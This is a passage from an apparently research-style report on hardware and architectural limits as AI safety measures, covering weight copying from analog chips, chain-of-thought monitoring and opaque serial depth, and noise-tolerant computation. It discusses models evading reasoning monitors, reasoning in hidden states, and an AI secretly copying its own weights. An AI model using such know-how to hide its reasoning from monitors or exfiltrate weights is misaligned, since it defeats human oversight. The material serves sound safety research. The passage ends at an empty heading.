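The best reply is that the operator can control the outputs. Hiding the probabilities would make each answer less informative, and at a limit of 10 tokens a second, collecting the 67 billion tokens would take more than 200 years. A thief might then get very little. But a student model trained for only one dangerous skill could probably learn it from far fewer examples, and a commercial service that answers millions of questions cannot run at 10 tokens a second. Uncopyable weights do make theft harder, but how much harder depends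 largely on output limits, which a developer could also place on a digital model.

### Digital originals and training in place

Running a network on analog hardware does not by itself prevent copying. Developers usually train the network digitally and then program its weights into the analog devices. They have also adapted language models so that the same weights work on chips with different errors. The digital original remains on a disk, where a thief can copy it like any other file. To get the protection Hinton describes, a developer would have to train the network on the device that will run it.

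Analog devices make training hard. Training adjusts a weight with electrical pulses that raise or lower its conductance. In real devices, an upward pulse and a downward pulse do not cancel out, so random fluctuations that would otherwise average to zero can push a weight steadily in one direction. Some training methods correct for this by comparing each device with a stored reference value, but the correction fails if the reference is slightly wrong.

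One remedy is to reverse the sign of the signal from time to time. Suppose the true adjustment is 0.05 and a faulty reference adds 0.02, giving 0.07. With the sign reversed, the device records -0.05 + 0.02 = -0.03, which becomes 0.03 when the circuit restores the sign. The average of 0.07 and 0.03 is 0.05, so the error cancels out.

Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at IBM in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*. They trained an image classifier with 26.6 million weights digitally, transferred the weights, with random errors, to simulated analog devices, and continued training there on two or five new categories of picture. The result was about 2% behind a network that did everything digitally, and the gap was larger on the harder task.

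This is encouraging for analog training but gives limited support to mortal computation. The experiment was a simulation that started from a digital original. Training entirely on the simulated analog devices gave worse results on both tasks. An earlier demonstration on real hardware, which Fagbohungbe and colleagues cite, used only a three-layer network. They leave language models to future work, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 100,000 times as many weights as their classifier.

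A developer could train a network digitally, transfer it to an analog device, and then delete the original. Continued training would gradually fit the network to its device. This would avoid some of the loss in accuracy, but outsiders would have to trust that the developer had deleted every digital copy. Requiring training from scratch on the device would be safer, but it would prohibit the method that currently works better.

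Developers may also have little reason to accept such a rule. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a reader called nicky doubted that mortal machines would be widely used unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary ones. Owners benefit greatly from being able to copy a trained model. A company with a million customers can train a digital model once and run as many copies as it needs, but it would have to teach each mortal machine separately.

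### Reading the weights out

Even a network that learned entirely in place might still be copyable. An engineer could duplicate it by measuring what each element does, without knowing the settings. In a grid of analog devices, the engineer could send a signal of 1 to one row and none to the others, and each column would then output the effective weight of a single device, including any faults. In the earlier example, doing this on the second row gives -0.31, even though the setting is -0.258. The engineer could then adjust an element in another grid until it also gave -0.31.

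Reading the weights need not take long. A network with 70 billion weights would fill about 267,000 grids of 512 rows and 512 columns, and each grid needs one reading per row. At one microsecond per reading, reading all the grids one after another would take a little over two minutes. Repeating every reading a hundred times to average out the noise would take about four hours. Writing the values to a new machine would take longer, but an engineer could also store them as a digital file.

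The copy would not be exact, because an element may respond differently to strong and weak signals or be affected by its neighbours. The gears to ascension accepts that a network that has learned to use its own errors will behave differently on other hardware, but suggests that scanning the device and also using distillation could give a better copy than distillation alone.

The IBM simulations offer some support for this. Fagbohungbe and colleagues added random errors to the digital weights during the transfer and then let training continue. Final accuracy hardly changed until the errors reached about 15% with two categories and about 10% with five. A thief with a rough copy and some training data might be able to repair it by training it further. The repair could be harder if the network was trained on its own device from the start, since its weights would depend on that device's faults.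 The lower threshold with five categories also suggests that more demanding tasks need a more accurate copy.

A designer could make copying harder by passing analog signals straight from one layer to the next, with no converters in between to measure them. An attacker would then have to work out the weights from the combined effect of many layers, which is much harder than reading one grid at a time. But the attacker could still distil the network through its outputs, and safety researchers would lose access to the internal activations they study to understand what a model is doing.

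## The case for limiting how much a model can reason out of sight

Researchers can read the text a language model writes, but they can't yet follow its reasoning from recordings of its internal activations. Most language models have little memory for carrying a calculation forward internally, so they have to write down intermediate results, where a person or another program can check them. Some researchers therefore want to preserve this limit. Unlike Bostrom's stunting, it isn't meant to weaken the model, which can still write as much as it needs.

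### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, the model sends activations through all the layers once (a forward pass). Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation per token, however hard the next token is to predict. Each round can include a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but 80 rounds leave little room for a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before.

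The key-value cache doesn't remove this limit. It keeps internal results from earlier tokens, but those results can only move upward through the layers. The 50th layer's result for one token can influence later tokens only from the 51st layer on. A chain of purely internal steps therefore ends at the 80th layer, however long the text gets.

Only the token the model chooses goes back to the first layer. If the model writes "carry the 7", it reads the 7 there and has another 80 layers to use it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

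### What the theorems assume about precision

Suppose a model has to track five cups, A to E, through a list of moves. The first move swaps the first two cups, which gives B A C D E. The second brings the last cup to the front, which gives E B A C D. The third swaps the second and fourth cups, which gives E C A B D. Each move is called a permutation, and working out the combined effect of several moves is called composing them. A model that writes down the order after every move only has to apply one move at a time to five letters, so it can work through any list that fits in its context window.

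A model that writes nothing has to compose the whole list within its fixed number of layers. Theorists study this case by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The class TC⁰ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible.

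The answer depends on precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) assumes that each number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input, and proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in AC⁰ without a chain of thought. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute whether a long list contains an odd number of 1s. Tracking two cups through a list of "swap" and "leave" instructions requires that computation, so no such transformer can do it for lists of every length.

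The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers with log precision, in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. An input of a million tokens would need about 20 bits, or some fixed multiple of 20, which is enough to store a count up to a million. These transformers are limited to the larger class TC⁰. A TC⁰ circuit can easily track two cups by counting the swaps, but it cannot track five unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a seemingly larger class. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

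Written steps remove these limits. Li and colleagues prove that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Roughly, each step records the output of one gate. In their experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, especially for models with few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) later found, however, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, that a number of written steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more. For a million-token input, that means about 20 steps versus about a million. On standard assumptions, a transformer with only the shorter chain still couldn't always determine whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.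 This helps anyone reading the text, because a model can't generally replace a long calculation with a brief note.

All these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish what an 80-layer model can do with a list of 1,000 moves. The cups are a fairly easy case, because a model could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, reducing 1,000 moves to 500, then 250, and so on down to one after ten rounds. A million moves would take 20 rounds, so 80 layers would be enough even at four layers per round, if training found such a solution.

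Other tasks have no known shortcut. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat. Without the divisor's factors, the only known way to get the thousandth result is to compute every earlier one first. For safety, it matters whether planning a harmful act is more like this repeated squaring or tracking cups. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that low-depth circuits probably can't solve one standard planning problem, choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. That applies to the hardest cases, and a particular harmful plan may be much easier.

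### From limited depth to a safety argument

Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations used this limit to argue for monitoring. Hinton endorsed the argument. The most severe harms, such as an AI secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection. Such planning takes a long series of reasoning steps, and in a transformer a long enough series has to pass through the chain of thought. People can usually understand the chain of thought because the model learned language from human writing. A monitor that reads it could therefore catch a plan before the model carries it out.

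A model may think out loud because it needs to (necessity) or because it tends to (propensity). Models often write out reasoning that they could have done internally, and researchers have caught misbehaving models writing things like "Let's hack". This tendency helps researchers detect misbehavior, but further training could remove it. Necessity is more dependable because even a model that wanted to hide its plans would have to write out its reasoning.

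Limiting hidden reasoning also makes a safety case easier to build. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evidence that models can't cause catastrophes "through single forward passes alone". This is an inability argument, but only about the model without its written reasoning, which is much less capable than the whole system. The developer could then rely on monitoring for anything the model can do only by writing out its reasoning.

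The argument conflicts with some other proposals for limiting memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to cut an AI's short-term memory to a few items, which would leave almost no room for readable reasoning. To keep its reasoning visible, a model should have little hidden working memory and plenty of written working memory.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. They break the network down into operations on at most two numbers and count how many must happen one after another. Counting layers would be a cruder way to measure hidden reasoning, since engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Under the operation count, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

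They illustrate the method with a tiny network of one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by its weights and one to apply a non-linear function. The second layer takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to apply the function. The output takes three steps to multiply and add, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

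For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the larger model's depth. These figures are upper limits, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that does the same job.

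Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and S is the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling d adds less than 5%. Developers can therefore make a model much larger by increasing d without letting it reason for much longer unseen.

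Requiring low-precision chips would do little to tighten this limit, because it would leave the number of sequential steps almost unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues count operations on 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can pack two 16-bit numbers into the space of one. That saves one step in some long sums. For example, adding 1,152 numbers takes 10 steps instead of 11. Rounding might still make a model worse at internal reasoning.

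Sheffield and colleagues' main contribution is a rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce that kind of output from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must not have added new symbols without human meanings, or retrained the model to use existing ones as a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low depth score doesn't guarantee clear text. They accept this weakness because the rule lets a developer calculate the depth before spending money on training.

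By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a recent exception because it uses a component that passes more information internally along the text, which they find somewhat concerning.

### Designs that reason in hidden states

A developer could remove the limit by letting activations return to the lower layers. Meta's experimental COCONUT does this by feeding the model's final activations back into its first layer in place of a written token. If those activations were 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, each step would carry about 131,000 bits, compared with about 17 for a written token. A looped transformer makes a smaller change by running its layers several times before it writes each token.

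The table applies such designs to the 80-layer model above.

| Design | What returns to the lower layers | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only the written token | 6,880 |
| Looped transformer, four passes per token | Activations, between passes | 27,520 |
| Hidden-state reasoning, 1,000 steps | Activations, after every step | 6,880,000 |
| Hidden memory that lasts between tasks | Stored activations, including those from earlier tasks | No fixed limit |

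Agents that keep ordinary notes and files don't add to this depth, as long as the notes are in readable language.

For some designs, the result depends on a judgement about what people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing hidden information between rounds along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret that information, and 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for interpreting activations can fully replace readable text, particularly in larger models.

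The limit comes from the network's design, not the hardware. The same GPU can run a standard transformer or one that reasons in hidden states, so a developer can remove the limit by changing software. Developers have some reason to do so if hidden reasoning turns out to take less compute than written reasoning or to be more capable.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, may be a step in that direction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They note reports that Astra may be a looped transformer, but say the cause of its reduced monitorability is unclear.

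### How much models now do without written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how difficult a maths problem models can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

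Another estimate covers a wider range of tasks but is less certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Astra had to answer 37 sets of questions immediately. It got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, so the test had too few hard questions to show the limit of its ability. The short-answer questions alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. For tasks that Astra gets right 80% of the time, the same method gave about a minute and a half.

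The results vary a lot between tasks. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the last, without an error. It solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar but involve arithmetic. A horizon in minutes therefore doesn't translate directly into a number of reasoning steps. A person may need half an hour for a problem that a model solves by recalling a similar one, or by trying many approaches in parallel. Still, Astra does far more internally than earlier models, so fewer tasks require it to write.

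The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also help. Better prediction is a central aim of that training, so developers can't easily avoid the effect. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as the models become more intelligent.

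AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) similarly concludes, from tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. They had warned in May that this kind of oversight was likely to erode.

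### When the text does not match the computation

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that can add 17 and 26 internally might write out the method taught in schools without having used it. It might also give a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds.

Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is often incomplete. Their argument from necessity covers only tasks that are too long for the model to do internally, such as a thousand rounds of squaring, where it needs the written results to continue. A model can add 17 and 26 without writing out any steps, so the steps it does write are little evidence of how it got the answer. Researchers can check whether a model relies on its written results by changing a number halfway through and seeing whether the final answer changes too.

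Experiments give this reply some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to evade a monitor and still succeed at the tasks. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card, its account of the model's safety tests, that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told it to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out particular content on request, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

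The reply has limits even for long tasks. If a model has to write out its reasoning, the text contains information the model uses, but a reader may not understand it, and the text may not include the harmful part. A model could write out a long, innocent-looking calculation while making one short, harmful decision internally. Some harms also take very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

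For shorter tasks, developers can try to strengthen a model's habit of writing down its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to write more informative reasoning made it easier to monitor in several settings, including after its monitorability had declined. The paper leaves open how well the improvement survives further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. A model trained this way could still solve a short task without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring would depend on the habit lasting.

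## The case that limits raise costs and leave ability in place

A hardware limit keeps an AI safe only if nobody can restore the lost ability, and sceptics argue that somebody usually can. If chips make errors, the operator can run each step several times and compare the results. If memory is short, the operator can often use a slower method that needs less of it. If arithmetic is coarse, the operator can store extra numbers to make up for it. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.74 became 0.60, but a second 4-bit number with a finer scale could store the missing 0.14. The pair would take twice the space and lose almost no precision.

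Hardware-aware training also helps networks keep their ability despite hardware limits, and a network trained on a noisy chip tends to become resistant to the noise even if nobody planned for this. The theory behind the sceptical view predates modern AI and began with the unreliable parts of early computers.

### Voting among unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. His 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), treat a computer as a network of gates. Each gate takes a few inputs of 0 or 1 and produces one output, which is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the other gates.

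His first method is to run three copies of a computation and take the majority answer. If each copy is independently wrong with probability p, the probability that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the vote itself makes no errors, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

But the gate that counts the votes is unreliable too. If it errs with probability e, the result is wrong when the majority is wrong and the gate works, or when the majority is right and the gate fails. The new error is

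p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

The table shows what happens when the machine votes repeatedly, with each round using three independent results from the round before.

| Round of voting | Error when the voting gate errs 1% of the time | Error when the voting gate errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 1.07% | 33.1% |
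| 5 | 1.03% | 35.4% |
| After many rounds | 1.03% | 50% |

With the better gate, voting lowers the error rate of a bad signal and then keeps it near 1.03%. The error can't fall below 1% because the last gate itself fails 1% of the time. With the worse gate, voting adds errors even to a good signal, and the output drifts towards a coin toss. The threshold between the two cases is e = 1/6, or about 16.7%.

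Voting preserves a value but doesn't compute anything new. When a gate combines inputs that are supposed to differ, one wrong input may spoil the output, so errors add up. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing with voting. With his basic arrangement, he could prove that errors stay under control only if each gate errs less than 0.73% of the time. If each gate errs 0.41% of the time, the final error rate settles at 2%. He noted that extra voting between computing steps would raise the 0.73% limit, but three-way voting can't help once gates err a sixth of the time.

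The proof also assumes that errors are independent. If a manufacturing fault makes all three copies wrong together 0.1% of the time, voting among them cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%. Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to assume that every part fails at the same constant rate.

### What reliability costs

Von Neumann's first method roughly triples the number of gates for each step added to the longest chain of computation, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates. He called the method impractical and devised another, which he named multiplexing.

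Multiplexing replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same message. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as 0 if at most 7% are. After each computing step, another set of gates pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. The machine shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, so the correct wires usually override a few wrong ones.

When gates err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 fails in about 3 of every 10 billion. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, and wanted it to average eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Since the method uses three gates per wire, the computer would need about 105 million tubes instead of 2,500. Making the bundles another 25% larger would make it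 roughly 1,600 times as reliable.

The Soviet mathematicians Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved that a reliable noisy network never needs more than a logarithmic factor of extra gates. Going from a million gates to a billion raises that factor by only 50%. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) showed that a constant factor is enough for "almost all" functions of 0s and 1s, however large the network.

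Some functions do need the logarithmic factor, including parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had claimed this, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found problems in their proof and supplied a new one. Parity needs this factor because a mistake about any single input changes the answer. Suppose a network reads each of a million inputs over three wires, and each wire errs 1% of the time. On average, all three wires will be wrong for one of the inputs, making the answer nearly worthless. Longer lists need more wires per input.

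Noise also slows the network, because it has to be deeper. Evans and Schulman, in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, proved that when errors in both directions are equally likely, a part with noise level e passes on at most (1 − 2e)² of the information about an input. That is 96% at 1% noise and 64% at 10%. The signal fades along every path, so the network needs more paths from each input to the output, and therefore more layers. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, restates the resulting bound on depth. For three-input gates and a very long input, the bound requires at least 4% more layers than the error-free minimum at 1% noise, and 68% more at 10%.

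These proven minimums are much lower than the overhead of the known methods. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) compared the two for gates that err 0.1% of the time. In von Neumann's construction, about 31% of the layers only correct errors, while the best lower bound was 0.2%.

The gap is a problem for using noise as a safety limit. An enormous overhead could prevent an ability as effectively as an impossibility proof, but only if no method with a much lower overhead exists. Von Neumann's second method, presented in the same set of lectures as the first, reduced the overhead for a chain of 160 steps from an impossible number of gates to tens of thousands per original gate. A safety case that relied on the first method's overhead would have failed as soon as someone thought of the second.

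### Where noise stops computation altogether

Noise above a certain level makes general computation impossible in at least some kinds of network. The exact results are for formulas, which are networks where each gate sends its output to only one other gate.

| Gates in the formula | Error rate at which reliable computation becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| Two-input NAND | 8.9% |
| Any three-input gates | 16.7% |
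| Any five-input gates | 23.3% |
| Any seven-input gates | 27.1% |
| Any 101-input gates | 43.8% |

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) gives the first figure, which is for NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and any digital circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. Hajek and Weller proved the limit for three inputs, and the rest follow from a formula in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003). Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise because they can take a majority vote over more copies of a bit at once.

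The exact limits assume that every gate fails at precisely the stated rate. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". If engineers know only an upper bound on the error rate, the limit for three-input gates lies between 8.4% and 16.7%.

A regulator could not easily use such a noise threshold to remove only dangerous abilities, which makes this an especially sharp case of Bostrom's dilemma about stunting. An operator can restore any computation by adding parts if the noise is below the threshold, but if it is above, large computations of every kind fail, including the useful ones.

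Noise would limit a machine more if the number of gates were also capped, because the owner couldn't add gates to compensate. At 0.5% noise, von Neumann's multiplexing with bundles of 14,000 wires uses 42,000 gates to do the work of one reliable gate, so a chip capped at 42 billion noisy gates would do the work of a million reliable ones. But a regulator could get the same reduction by allowing only a million reliable gates.

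### Errors in analog networks

Voting works well on 0s and 1s because a slightly disturbed 1 still counts as a 1. Analog values have no such margin. If three devices read a weight of 0.90 as 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93, there is no majority, and the operator can only average the readings. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) points out that averaging N copies reduces random noise only by a factor of √N. Making the noise 100 times smaller would take 10,000 copies.

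They propose a more efficient code based on grid cells, neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. Each group of grid cells represents a position as a phase in a repeating cycle, and different groups have cycles of different lengths. Remainders work in a similar way. Suppose a machine stores a whole number from 0 to 14 as its remainders after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11. The number 8 becomes 2, 3, 1 and 8. If noise changes the third remainder to 2, 8 still matches three of the four remainders, and no other number in the range matches more than two, so the machine can recover the 8.

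Zlokapa and colleagues use phases instead of whole-number remainders and let the network compute on values while they are still encoded. They prove that if the noise is below a threshold, a network of noisy neurons can do the work of N perfect gates with a total error of at most ε. The number of neurons needed grows in proportion to N log(N/ε). They also simulated such a network multiplying two-bit numbers, and the number of neurons grew as the theory predicted. This calculation is very small compared with running a language model, so it supports the principle but doesn't give a realistic estimate of the overhead.

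Networks can also learn to resist noise through ordinary training. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained recurrent networks to recognise simple patterns by reading one symbol at a time and carrying an internal state forward. When they added a little noise, the neurons moved towards the extremes of their range, and the network's internal states formed separate clusters, much like the states of a digital machine.

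This helps because of the shape of a typical neuron's response. Tanh, for example, is steep near zero and flat at both ends. If noise moves the input by up to 0.3 either way, an input of 0.2 gives outputs from about -0.10 to 0.46. An input of 3 gives outputs from 0.991 to 0.997, so nearly all of the noise disappears. The network had in effect learned to restore its signals after each step, a process von Neumann had to design by hand.

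A designer can do something similar deliberately. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network without loops can compute reliably with noisy analog units if its designer multiplies all the weights by a large enough factor. The signals grow while the noise stays the same size, and the network needs no extra units. On a real chip this would work only up to a point, because a device can conduct only so much current and some kinds of noise grow with the signal.

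### What a fixed noisy network cannot do

The best theoretical result on the other side concerns networks with loops. Maass and Sontag describe an earlier proof by Maass and Pekka Orponen that a noisy analog network of fixed size can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can track whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, which takes two states, but it can't check whether the brackets match in a text of any length, because there is no limit on how many open brackets it might have to count.

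That limit applies to ordinary computers too, since a laptop has a fixed number of bits and therefore a fixed, though enormous, number of states. If the noise never exceeds a small bound, an analog network can do everything that finite automata can.

Gaussian noise is more damaging. It follows a bell curve, so large errors are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag prove that a network with such noise can't reliably detect whether a sequence of arbitrary length began with a 0. For all inputs beyond a certain length, its output can depend only on the last few symbols. This holds even if the designer chooses the network's size, its weights and the amount of noise. A journal version, *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution*, appeared in 1999.

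The proof shows that the network gradually loses information about its early inputs, including the first symbol of a long sequence. At every step, noise has at least some small probability, c, of sending the network to a new state unrelated to its previous one. After t steps, the starting state therefore has at most (1 − c)ᵗ of its original influence. If c is 1%, at most half of that influence remains after 69 steps, and at most 0.004% after 1,000.

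### Why both results are true

Von Neumann chooses a machine large enough for a computation of known length, while Maass and Sontag fix the machine and let the input grow without limit. A fixed machine can also restore its signals, but at each step there is some chance of an error too large for it to correct, and given unlimited time such an error will happen.

Suppose a machine stores one bit in a bundle of 20,000 wires and refreshes it a billion times a second. If each refresh counts as one operation, von Neumann's figures put the chance of failure at about 10⁻¹⁸ per refresh, so the bit lasts about 30 years on average. With 25,000 wires, it lasts more than half a million years. Both machines eventually lose the bit, as Maass and Sontag's result requires, but 25% more wires preserves it far longer than an AI is likely to need for any task.

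Gács (1986) explains that information stored in a noisy machine is subject to decay, so the machine must actively refresh it, and that reliable computation needs a great deal of parallel hardware. If a rule prevented operators from adding parts or restoring signals, the forgetting theorem would describe real machines much more closely. The theorem would apply best to a small, sealed analog device that had to store information for a long time.

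Today's language models are far from that case. They work on texts of limited length, and they can reread earlier text instead of holding all of it in a fading internal state. Writing a token also removes some noise. If the model's internal result favours the word "seven" strongly enough, small errors don't change which word it writes, and the next step starts from the same word as it would on a perfect chip. This protection is only partial, because errors in the key-value cache can persist. But the chain of thought that lets people monitor a model would also help it reason reliably on noisy hardware.

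### The brain as an existence proof

Sceptics can also point to the brain, which works despite noisy components. *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, by Maass and Natschläger, notes that neuroscientists have long known that synapses, the connections between neurons, are unreliable. Zlokapa and colleagues treat about 50% as a realistic failure rate. Maass and Natschläger's model suggests that the brain could cope by representing a quantity as the activity of a whole pool of neurons, so that no single synapse matters much.

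Synapses are not very precise either. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that their strengths fall into about 26 distinguishable levels. Storing one of 26 levels takes about 4.7 bits, slightly more than a 4-bit weight uses. The estimate is indirect because it uses size as a proxy for strength.

People also have little working memory. The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in 2001 that adults can hold only about four items in mind when they can't rehearse or group them. Human output is slow too. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that behaviours from typing to playing video games convey about 10 bits a second. A fast typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and each carries roughly one bit because English text is predictable. People still do science and engineering despite these limits.

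The 10-bits-a-second figure is a problem for proposals that rely on slowing an AI down. A model throttled to 10 tokens a second still writes about seven words a second, more than three times as fast as that typist. Anyone who considers such a model safe therefore has to explain why its slowness would prevent harm that slower humans can cause. One possible answer is that other people have time to notice and stop them.

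How the brain computes reliably is still uncertain. Von Neumann applied his multiplexing method to the nervous system and found that the method would need bundles of more than 20,000 lines to go 10,000 years between serious errors. He thought this was possible given the brain's size, but doubted that the brain follows such a rigid plan. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

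The later code by Zlokapa and colleagues works with less reliable parts. Using 10 cycle lengths and 3,000 repetitions, numbers similar to those in grid cells, they found that the network could tolerate synapses that fail about 70% of the time and nearly three times the random variation they expect in real neurons. Brain-like codes could therefore be good enough to correct errors during computation, although no experiment has confirmed that the brain uses them this way.

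The best reply to the argument from the brain is that the brain is very large, with roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, about 36 times the 2.8 trillion weights in Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 4.7 bits each, the synapses could store about 59 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Cowan's limit of four items is also less restrictive than it sounds, because one item can be a familiar idea that draws on years of learning. A chess player can treat a whole arrangement of pieces as one item, and a physicist can do the same with a theory.

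The brain therefore shows that a very large machine can be capable despite noise, coarse weights, a small working memory and slow output, but not that a small one can. The stricter reading of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit would allow 2.5 billion weights at 4 bits, about one for every 40,000 synapses in the brain. We can infer little from human abilities about what a machine of that size could do.

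## How neural networks perform on noisy analog and neuromorphic chips

Von Neumann's threshold applies to gates that compute with 0s and 1s, so it can't be used to estimate how much ability a trained network loses on a real noisy chip. Since 2025, researchers have studied this loss in language models of up to 32 billion weights. Nearly all their tests are simulations in which ordinary hardware runs the model and software adds errors like those of analog chips. These errors usually make a model much less accurate, but preparing the model for them usually restores most of the lost accuracy.

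### Four kinds of error

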